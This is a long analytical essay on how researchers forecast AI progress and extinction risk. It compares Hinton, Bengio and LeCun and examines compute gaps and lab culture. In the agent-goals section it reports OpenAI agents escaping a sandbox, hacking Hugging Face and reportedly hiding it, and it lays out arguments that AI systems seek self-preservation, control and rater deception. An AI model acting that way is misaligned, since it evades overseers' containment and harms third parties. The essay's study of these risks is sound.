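Letters can reach people whom surveys miss. The 2023 ESPAI probably included only about 56 employees of frontier companies, while the first-day list for *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in ESPAI because of its questions, signed the statement against Anthropic. The July list is the best available evidence that many frontier staff at different companies will publicly acknowledge a risk of losing control. It is some evidence against the suspicion that only outsiders worry about this, but it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the average company researcher's timeline.

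Named signatures also let readers follow people when they change jobs. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the extinction statement in 2023 as Berkeley professors and *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 as vice-presidents at Meta and Google. Joining a company evidently didn't stop either of them from warning about AI in public, although both had senior colleagues who signed too.

A survey could make these lists more useful by asking respondents which letters they had seen, whether they signed, and why. If respondents also gave a date for HLMI and a probability of extinction, an analyst could compare the forecasts of signers and non-signers within each sector. Such a survey might find, for example, that company researchers who declined to sign were as worried as professors who signed, but declined out of concern for their jobs.

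## Comparing the Turing Award winners who disagree about extinction risk

Some prominent scientists have given their own dates and probabilities, whereas open letters don't show how likely the signers think a catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. They are useful to compare because they share a specialty as well as the prize, and LeCun has worked with both of the others. Differences in subfield and seniority, which complicate the surveys, can't explain much of their disagreement.

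### What each has said, and when

| | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Toronto (now emeritus) | Montreal | New York University |
| Other main posts | Google, 2013–2023 | LawZero, since 2025 | Facebook (now Meta), 2013–2025, then AMI Labs |
| Wait for human-level AI, before 2023 | Decades | Decades or centuries | No firm date |
| Wait for human-level AI, 2023–2024 | 5 to 20 years | 5 to 20 years | About a decade, perhaps much longer |
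| Stated risk, 2023–2024 | 10–20% for extinction within 30 years | About 20% for a catastrophe | Effectively zero |
| Late 2026 | "Significant chance" of extinction | "Racing towards huge dangers" | Not worried "at all" |

Hinton was gloomy about AI long before he left Google. In 2015, two years into the job, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, but that the prospect of discovery was too sweet to give up. A reporter for *The New Yorker* recorded the conversation. At the time, Hinton didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, but in early 2023 he brought that date much closer. In September 2026 he told the BBC that he had once thought a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which relayed a Business Insider report.

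Hinton's estimate is less settled than its frequent repetition suggests. In 2024 he said that his own guess was above 50% but that he quoted 10–20% because other people he knew gave lower estimates. In the BBC interview he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate, said that nobody knew how to make a good one, and dismissed 1% as silly. Six weeks later, the headline of an interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". By 20 November he had told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he saw "a significant chance" of extermination. His estimate is unlikely to have fallen tenfold and recovered within ten weeks, so the 1% figure is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

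According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called Hinton's 10–20% estimate "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but he more or less concedes that the number is rough.

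Bengio reversed his position more sharply. In an essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Lately he has talked less about how likely a catastrophe is than about how much risk people should tolerate, writing that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". That principle is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk, and his most recent warning, in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* on 24 November, doesn't make clear which estimate he holds.

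LeCun has changed his views on risk the least. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". Three years later he said he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The "zero concerns" in that headline referred to recent incidents with rogue AI agents. He is vaguer about when human-level AI will arrive. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it would take at least a decade and probably much more, but by October he was saying years, if not a decade.

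A date in the mid-2030s would fall well within the ranges that Hinton and Bengio gave in 2023, and long before ESPAI's 2047 forecast for HLMI. LeCun's lack of alarm about extinction therefore doesn't depend on believing that human-level AI is generations away. He disagrees with the other two mainly about how suddenly AI will improve and how hard it will be to control.

### Copies that pool what they learn

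Comparing digital computers with brains led Hinton to change his mind in 2023. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units are connected. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a network and give each one different data. Each copy computes how its weights should change, and the engineers average these changes so that every copy benefits from what the others learned.

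People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student has to work out what to change in their own head. Hinton says in his talks that a sentence carries about 100 bits. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, can share 16 trillion bits in one exchange, equivalent to about 160 billion sentences. The weights can also be kept after any machine running them is gone, because engineers can load them onto another.

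This is an argument that AI could come to know far more than any person. To argue that AI could cause human extinction, Hinton also needs a claim about its goals. He explained this step in an *Atlantic* interview, which Ma (2026) summarises in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In his example, someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that the request was meant to give people a better world. But even a well-meaning system might take control away from people, because having control helps with almost any task.

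The best reply is that knowing more than us wouldn't by itself make an AI hostile. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that evolution gave social animals such as humans a drive to dominate, and that machines have no such history. Intelligence alone wouldn't make an AI want to rule us, just as the cleverest people aren't generally the ones who seek power. A more practical objection is that the pooling happens when a company trains a network, so the company can control when it happens and what goes in. Copying also doesn't speed up physical experiments, such as those that depend on cells growing.

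These objections work well against the idea that intelligence leads to malice, but they don't address the point about control. Hinton's carbon dioxide system needed only a goal and the ability to work out what would help achieve it, not a drive to dominate.

### Agents that acquire goals

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, Bengio gives a fuller account of where such goals might come from. He begins with how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people pursuing their own goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward the model for reaching correct answers through a private chain of reasoning, completing tasks with software tools, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of.

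In Bengio's account, training produces a system that searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, and larger models with more training search better. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a good enough search will tend to find them even if nobody asked for them. Imitating human writing may strengthen this tendency, because that writing is full of people trying to survive. Pleasing raters is also a vague goal that a system can achieve by flattering or deceiving them. Bengio stresses that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for how the systems behave, and that his argument doesn't require the systems to be conscious.

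Bengio wants to build an AI without goals of this kind. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. Its "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an action planned by another company's agent would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability is above a set limit. Canada and Germany have since put CAN$300 million into the project, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

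LeCun has a simpler explanation for the incidents that worry Bengio. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was running them, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. His explanation has considerable merit, because the agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw. We don't need a theory of self-preservation to explain why they attacked something.

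But a leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they hid what they were doing, as Hinton says they did. If LeCun is right, better containment should largely end the problem, whereas if Bengio is right, attempts to get around containment should become more serious as models improve. According to Ma, OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, some of which occurred after it had added safeguards. This is mild evidence for Bengio, though LeCun could fairly answer that the new safeguards were bad too.

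Bengio's proposed system, which only answers questions, would become part of an agent as soon as someone asked it which action would work best and then carried out the answer. Companies also make money from agents, so they would need a reason to accept a guardrail that slows those agents down. Even if LawZero succeeds in building this system, it could still depend on governments or competitors to get anyone to use it.

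### Objectives built into the machine

LeCun's case begins with the limits of language models. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance.

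The weak point in this argument is the word "irretrievably", because a model can catch mistakes by going back over its reasoning. If it repaired 99% of them, the effective error rate would fall to one in 100,000, and the 5,000-token answer would be correct about 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards this kind of repair.

LeCun's other argument is about data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second, or about 10^14 bytes over that time. That is as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, yet the child understands gravity and knows that objects don't vanish behind a sofa. He concludes that AI should learn from video and other sensory data by building a world model, which predicts what will happen next. *A toddler beats ChatGPT*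 (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build such models and considers language models a dead end.

By October 2026, LeCun was making exceptions for mathematics and software development. At an event in Seoul, he said that current AI otherwise mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. The software exception matters a great deal for takeoff, because AI research consists largely of writing and running software. A system that predicts the physical world poorly could still speed up the development of its successor. LeCun expects gradual progress across many fields, so he doesn't think a superhuman AI could suddenly appear and take over. Hinton, by contrast, told Kennedy that AI able to develop its own next version is close.

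Even if language models do turn out to be a dead end, this only delays the danger. LeCun is trying to build the machines that would succeed where language models fail, so he needs a separate argument that those machines will be safe. He offered one in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The machine would use its world model to predict the result of each possible plan, then choose the plan with the lowest total cost:

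total cost = distance from the goal + penalties for breaking safety rules

Under LeCun's proposal, developers would build penalties into the machine so that it couldn't change them through learning. A household robot, for instance, might face a large penalty for waving its arms while holding a knife near people. LeCun compares designing these penalties to writing laws, which people have been doing for thousands of years.

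The best objection comes from the same comparison, because people find loopholes in laws, and clever people with good lawyers find more of them. A machine that searches millions of plans for the best-scoring one will find any harmful plan that its designers forgot to penalise. The penalties also apply only to what the machine predicts, so they won't prevent harm it fails to predict. LeCun answers that engineers will find and fix such problems gradually, as they did with aircraft, and he said in Seoul that with proper standards AI development would be safer than building jets. But aircraft designers learned a lot from crashes, and Hinton replies, in the interview that Constantin describes, that "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over.

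Hinton and LeCun agree more about the remedy than their public dispute suggests. Hinton told the *Atlantic* that we might be safer with an AI whose main concern was our well-being. He made a similar proposal in 2025, and LeCun replied that it was a simplified version of what he himself had been recommending for years. The central question is whether engineers can specify a concern for people well enough, and test it thoroughly enough, before the machines become too capable to correct.

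### Which came first, the job or the opinion

If an employer shapes a researcher's views, the views should change after the job does. None of the three fits this pattern.

Hinton revised his timeline while he was still a vice-president at Google, and resigned in May 2023 because of it. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Leaving seems to have changed what he was willing to say in public more than what he believed. He might have given much the same answers to an anonymous survey in April 2023 as in June, while a count of his newspaper quotes would have made it look as if his views had suddenly changed.

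Bengio was a professor at Montreal when ChatGPT was released, and he kept that job as he changed his mind about extinction risk. He founded LawZero more than two years after the release. His admission of motivated reasoning shows that academics can have a stake in the question too, though his came from pride in his life's work rather than company shares. He also has a stake in his present position, since LawZero's funding depends on governments and donors believing that ordinary AI agents are dangerous.

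LeCun dismissed extinction risk throughout the twelve years he held both a university chair and a senior post at Meta, and he continued to dismiss it after leaving the company. His doubts about language models were one reason he left. Investors who share those doubts now have more reason to fund his own company, AMI Labs. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that he was raising $1 billion for the venture while warning that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion". However, he had set out his alternative to language models in 2022, well before he could profit from his doubts in this way.

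Hinton and LeCun each changed employers partly because of their opinions. If this is common, part of any gap between sectors comes from people moving to places that suit their beliefs. In his Transformer essay, Bengio urges people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies, though he accepts that those who stay have access to more information and resources. If many took his advice, surveys would show less worry among frontier staff even though nobody had changed their mind.

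### Other laureates

Richard Sutton won the 2024 award with Andrew Barto for developing reinforcement learning, the method at the centre of Bengio's worries. Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta who has also worked for DeepMind and a start-up, Keen Technologies. Like LeCun, he thinks language models are a dead end. But he expects digital minds to eventually succeed humans as the most powerful beings on Earth, and argues that we should prepare for this instead of fearing it. He could therefore give a high probability in answer to an ESPAI question about "permanent and severe disempowerment" without being alarmed. Barto has criticised companies for releasing AI to millions of people without proper safeguards, but this complaint is about engineering practice and doesn't imply any particular chance of extinction.

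Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 award, has long argued that machines that only find patterns in data can't properly reason about causes. Even so, he told the writer Martin Ford in 2018 that people were breeding a new species of intelligent animal, which would be tame at first but eventually have a will of its own, and that they should be very cautious. Andrew Yao, the 2000 winner and a professor at Tsinghua University, joined Hinton and Bengio in a 2024 *Science* article warning of extreme risks, including human extinction.

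LeCun, Sutton and Pearl have all found fundamental faults in the leading methods of their day, but each has a different attitude to more powerful AI. A researcher's doubts about language models are therefore a poor guide to whether they fear later AI systems.

### What three people can and cannot show

The three 2018 laureates are too few to show whether industry plays down the danger. In late 2026, the two who worry are Geoffrey Hinton, a retired professor, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor who runs a non-profit. Yann LeCun, who doesn't, is chairman of a company. If one company job were assigned at random among the three, it would go to LeCun a third of the time. The pattern also reverses if we compare Bengio before 2023, an academic who thought the risk was remote, with Dario Amodei, a chief executive who warns about it.

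Two of the three "godfathers of AI" are worried about extinction risk, but three people are too few to show how common that worry is among eminent researchers. Even if they had been chosen at random, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share who worry would run from 9% to 99%. They also influence one another. Hinton, for example, adjusts his estimate to account for other people's opinions.

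Individual cases are better at disproving general rules than at establishing them. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, which trained leading models, and was never persuaded that they threatened humanity, so access to a company's research isn't enough to make someone worry. Bengio was persuaded by a product that anyone could use, so inside access isn't necessary either. A reader who knew only that LeCun worked for Meta in 2023 and that Bengio was a professor might have guessed either man's position correctly, but would probably have guessed wrong about Hinton, who reached his conclusions while working at Google.

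## Testing the explanation that academics lack computing power

LeCun's years at Meta are only one case, and access to computing power could still affect what researchers expect on average. The argument runs like this:

1. Training a frontier model costs far more than a university can pay.
2. Academics therefore study smaller or older models.
3. They see less of how much models improve when companies train them with more computing power.
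4. They therefore expect slower progress.

Overwhelming evidence shows that frontier models are too expensive for universities. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether this affects forecasts, so we have to work out what else would be true if it did.

### What a university can afford to train

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models in 2025. Companies made 87, universities made one, and the two collaborated on five. A notable model must advance the state of the art, attract many citations or have historical importance, so the list shows who builds the leading systems, not who does the most research. Academics still write most of the papers on large general models. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found 4,851 with a senior author from academia and 1,425 with one from industry.

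In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used the term "compute divide" for the difference in resources between large firms and non-elite universities. They singled out non-elite universities because the top 50 universities, like large firms, had gained ground at AI conferences since 2012. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked at the quarter of notable models that used the most computing power for their time. Academic labs made about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s.

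In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academics what hardware they had. A typical respondent could use four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The team recruited respondents by word of mouth and on social media, so academics frustrated with their hardware may have been more likely to respond.

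The team also measured how long such machines would take to train Pythia, a family of open language models. The table gives the time in days. The A100 and H100 are Nvidia data-centre chips, and the H100 is newer.

| Parameters in the model | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

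A student can wait 18 days for a training run to finish, but can't train a frontier model. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, whereas leading models are now trained on tens of trillions. A model with ten times as many parameters as the largest in the table, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 330 times as much computation. Four A100s would take about 155 years, even if the model fit in their memory, which it wouldn't.

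Academic hardware is improving, but not nearly fast enough to catch up. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* and found that the median reported hardware was about 14 times as powerful in 2025 as in 2020. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) puts the doubling time for the computation used to train notable models at roughly five months, which would mean a 4,000-fold increase over five years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first includes papers from companies and the second also reflects longer training runs, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

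### Public supercomputers

Governments have tried to narrow the gap in computing power. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers access to computing power, data and models from public and private providers. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the NAIRR's operations centre (Bruch, 2026). The NSF is also spending $100 million on state and regional hubs, and Georgia Tech has opened a supercomputer called Nexus to researchers across the country (Georgia Tech, 2026).

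Britain's AI Research Resource started with £250 million and two machines. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that one of them, Isambard-AI, is the fifteenth most powerful supercomputer in the world. But 43 universities have used the scheme for 414 projects, so an academic who wins time on it gets only a small share of its computing power.

Public computing power is also unevenly spread. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities took about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023. A professor at a liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only four GPUs in a desktop computer. These differences help test the explanation because they allow a comparison between the forecasts of academics with plenty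 of computing power and those with very little.

### Most company researchers have few GPUs too

A 2022 survey of AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University makes the divide in computing power look much smaller. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) report in *Resource Democratization* that 274 academics and 120 company researchers had used similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most demanding recent project. Academics were more likely to say their computing needs had grown faster than their access, but no more likely to worry that a lack of computing power would limit their future contributions.

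GPU-hours are a rough measure because some GPUs are much faster than others. Khandelwal and colleagues put the A100 at about 310 trillion operations a second and the RTX 3090, a desktop chip common in universities, at about 70 trillion. Two researchers could therefore report the same number of hours even if one used more than four times as much computing power. This may partly explain why Besiroglu and colleagues found a bigger difference. In papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful, on average, as other teams did.

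A few very large projects can also make averages differ. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46. They saw no strong difference between academia and industry in the number of GPUs, although companies dominated the top of the range once chip speed was taken into account. Even in 2025, only about 12% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' count that gave a number used more than eight GPUs.

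The widest divide in computing power is therefore between a few well-equipped teams, mostly at companies, and everyone else. If computing power shapes forecasts, a company researcher with four GPUs should make similar forecasts to a professor with four GPUs, and a survey of industry as a whole should find only a small gap between industry and academia. That is roughly what ESPAI and the other large surveys find, but they would find the same thing if computing power had no effect on forecasts.

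### Old models in new papers

Academics do often study models behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used an index of general ability to compare the models in those papers with the best one available to the public at the time of testing. The median gap was about 10 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, reports that an 8-point gap corresponded to about four months of progress in 2026.

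The 10-point figure depends partly on guesswork, because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models had a score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. In medical research, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds that the newest model family named in a study was about four months old on average in early 2023 and about eighteen months old by mid-2026.

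A lack of GPUs is a poor explanation for most of this delay. A doctor who tests a commercial chatbot sends it questions over the internet, so switching to a newer one requires no new hardware, though it may cost more. Slow peer review could cause the same delay at a university with plenty of GPUs. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't test what causes the delay. Many of the people who write such papers also aren't AI researchers.

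The work that AI researchers choose provides better evidence about them. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied focused on pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge amount of data. Most used models that someone else had trained, especially Meta's Llama. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 17% of academics ran pre-training experiments on models with fewer than a billion parameters. So academics mostly see what a model can do after a company has finished making it.

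### What a small experiment can hide

Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error rate by 11%. A student who can vary computing power by a factor of ten sees the error rate fall from 40% to about 36%. Better data could easily reduce errors as much, so the student might reasonably conclude that scale is one modest influence among several. A company that has trained similar models across a millionfold range of computing power sees the error rate fall from 40% to about 20%.

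The student can still read about the company's results, however. OpenAI researchers published curves of this kind in 2020. A lack of computing power can explain a gap in forecasts only if the companies' unpublished results support different forecasts from the published ones, or if seeing a result is more convincing than reading about it. The second possibility is quite plausible, but it is a claim about psychology rather than computing power.

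Researchers can also believe that scaling has worked without expecting fast progress. In the CSET survey, 59% of researchers strongly agreed that more computing power had driven AI progress over the past decade, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. Someone can accept that AI will keep improving with scale and still think that money, chips or data will run out.

People can also have short timelines without training anything, as LEAP's superforecasters did.

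### Do academics with more GPUs forecast like company staff?

If this explanation is right, academics with more computing power should give forecasts closer to those of company staff. No published survey seems to cover both how much computing power academics have and when they expect HLMI.

CSET came closest to testing this explanation. Gelles and colleagues found that people who used more computing power were more likely to agree that it had driven progress and would continue to. We would expect this if the explanation were right, but the finding concerns beliefs about what causes progress, not forecasts of when it will happen. A researcher might think that progress depends on computing power and expect slow progress for that reason.

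Researchers' beliefs about scale could also affect how much computing power they use, since people who think scale matters have a reason to choose projects that need it. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects" that a lack of resources wouldn't block. Subfield could matter too, since Chen and colleagues found the most powerful hardware in papers on language-model agents, code and language modelling. CSET's online collection of survey materials, *Compute Survey 2022*, doesn't include the raw responses, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds among academics in the same subfield.

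Public computing schemes could provide a much better test. If NAIRR had more good applications than it could accept, it could choose some of the winners by lottery and, a year later, ask all the lottery entrants when they expect HLMI. Differences in temperament and subfield would tend to cancel out between winners and losers. If answers varied as much as they did in the 2019 survey, 200 winners and 200 losers would be enough to detect an expected wait for HLMI about 21% shorter among the winners. But the lottery would test only the effect of a modest grant, and a few hundred GPUs for a month might not change the mind of someone who would be persuaded by watching a frontier model train.

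### Do small companies forecast like universities?

If a lack of computing power explains academics' forecasts, staff at companies with little computing power should forecast more like academics than like staff at OpenAI. The interviews by Field and colleagues fit this prediction, though only three of the interviewees came from the rest of industry.

The larger surveys don't help test this explanation. ESPAI's published results don't separate small companies from large ones. CSET asked about company size, but only 17 respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and Gelles and colleagues don't report a question about timelines.

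The number of employees is also a bad substitute for the number of GPUs. A start-up with 40 staff and a billion dollars may have thousands of GPUs, while the AI team at a large insurance company may have eight. Researchers who want to test this prediction should ask respondents how large a training run they could start next month.

### Is the gap widest on scaling?

If academics disagree with company staff because they have seen less of the effect of scale, the two groups should differ most on questions about scaling and less on questions where access to GPUs gives no advantage, such as whether society would cope with mass unemployment.

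Field's survey gives weak evidence against this explanation. Company researchers were more doubtful than academics that existing methods could produce AGI, and the two groups differed less on this question than on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. But the industry group was very small. If answers about existing methods varied as much as those about catastrophic risk, the true averages could differ by up to 0.8 points in the direction Field found, or 0.6 points in the direction the explanation predicts. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted scaling, but no breakdown by sector has been published.

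AI Impacts may already have the data for a better test. Its 2022 survey asked how different AI would be today if researchers had had less computing power, data or funding, according to Gelles and colleagues. If company researchers credited computing power with much more of the progress than academics did, but the two groups gave similar answers about funding, the explanation would look considerably stronger.

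The explanation also implies that the forecast gap has grown since the early 2010s, when the compute divide was much narrower. Checking this would require forecast dates by sector from at least two rounds of ESPAI or a similar survey.

### Three months behind

An academic who can't afford to train a frontier model can still use one. Companies sell access to their public models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the best closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

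Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. The earlier analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models may therefore be further behind on unfamiliar problems than their public scores suggest. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

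Open weights aren't free to use, either. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each, but four A100s hold at most 320 gigabytes. So the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey would have to pay someone else to run the model or settle for a smaller one.

How much could a delay of three months matter? Suppose academics react to new models exactly as company staff do, but see them later. Then

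gap in forecast dates = delay × speed at which the forecast date is moving.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer in about a year. At that rate, a three-month delay in access would produce a gap of about three years between two groups' forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022 the date moved by only one year, so the same delay would have produced a gap of about two weeks. Late access could therefore cause a noticeable gap just after a surprise, but that gap should close once opinions settle, so late access can't explain a ten-year gap that persists from year to year.

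The three-year estimate is also too high for most academics, because they can use closed models on the day of release. Professors got ChatGPT at the same time as OpenAI's customers.

### Using a model and watching one train

A finished model shows what AI can do today, but forecasters also need to know how fast AI is improving and why. Seeing a model being made helps them learn this.

Suppose a company releases two models six months apart and the second scores much higher. An outsider can see the improvement but may not know whether the company used ten times as much computing power, cleaned its data or found a better training method. The cause matters for predicting the next model, because a tenfold increase in computing power is hard to repeat many times, while a new method might have plenty of gains left. Staff who worked on the training run know which changes the company made and which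 attempts failed.

Companies have become less willing to share this information. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 were released without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their most expensive models. Open-weight models also lack this information. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires.

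Academics can study the training of some models in detail. Lambert's examples include Pythia and OLMo. Pythia's developers saved copies at many stages of training, so a student can see when a particular ability appeared. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. These projects can teach academics a great deal about how training works, but they are too small to show what happens at the frontier.

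People who watch a model train can also draw the wrong lesson from it. Researchers first attributed much of the success of CLIP, an influential image model from OpenAI, to its training objective. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that more careful experiments, about three years later, showed that the objective deserved less credit. A company racing to release its next model may have little reason to run such experiments, and an academic who runs them on a few GPUs could better predict which improvements will continue.

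## Weighing insider knowledge against insular culture

Staff at frontier AI labs see new models before anyone else. They also work with colleagues who have seen the same models and mostly expect the same future. Either fact could explain their short timelines, which deserve much more weight if they come from early access than if they come from shared opinion.

If insider knowledge explains the difference, staff have evidence that would also persuade a sensible professor, and outsiders should move most of the way towards the staff forecasts. If culture explains it, staff have picked up their forecasts from one another, and agreement among a thousand of them is little more evidence than agreement among a handful. Both explanations are probably partly true. We can get an idea of how much each contributes by looking at how forecasts change when people join or leave a company and when private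 evidence becomes public.

### What researchers say about each other

All seven current frontier researchers in the interviews by Field and colleagues reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself, but a PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

A former frontier researcher gave the clearest version of the knowledge explanation, attributing the difference largely to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years ago, and the objections people raised at each stage, which "just turned out to be false". Someone who has watched several predicted limits fail to appear has good reason to doubt the next one. But little of this is secret, and a professor who tried each public model as it came out could have seen the same objections fail. Part of the inside experience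 may therefore just come from paying attention to the subject every day.

Academics described pressure in the other direction. One professor called scepticism "like a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. A frontier researcher thought academics also feared losing funding. Field and colleagues trace academics' caution to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and to peer review, which rewards criticism.

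This habit has often served academics well, since people who doubted the grand promises of earlier decades were right. It could also make academics slow to notice when a promise comes true. Fear of mockery may affect what they say more than what they believe. If so, they would probably give earlier dates in an anonymous survey than in a lecture, and ESPAI will be a better guide to their views than their public remarks.

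Culture in either industry or academia can cause a gap between their forecasts. An engineer may give a date five years too early because coworkers do, or a professor may give one five years too late because colleagues would laugh at an earlier one. Showing that a gap is cultural therefore doesn't show who is wrong. One frontier researcher found it "ironic" that academics seemed less clued in than many politicians. Someone with that opinion of academics probably won't learn much from even their good objections.

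### How far ahead insiders are

Companies can keep a model private for months. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4.

The faster models improve, the more progress a six-month lead hides. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on a combined score from many tests, and have gained about 29 a year since October 2025. A six-month lead therefore grew from 7 or 8 points to 14 or 15, about as much as a year of progress used to bring. If release schedules stay the same, outsiders now fall further behind.

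OpenAI gave the public an unusually clear look at this lead on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Employees who had seen those results in September would have had good reason to forecast earlier dates for AI milestones than a professor who had not, and might not have been free to explain why.

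The papers show that insiders' lead in knowledge can disappear in a day when outsiders can check the work themselves, as mathematicians can with a proof. Evidence about a company's own pace of research is harder to check. The papers don't show how long OpenAI's staff had known what the model could do.

Companies publish some of that evidence. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

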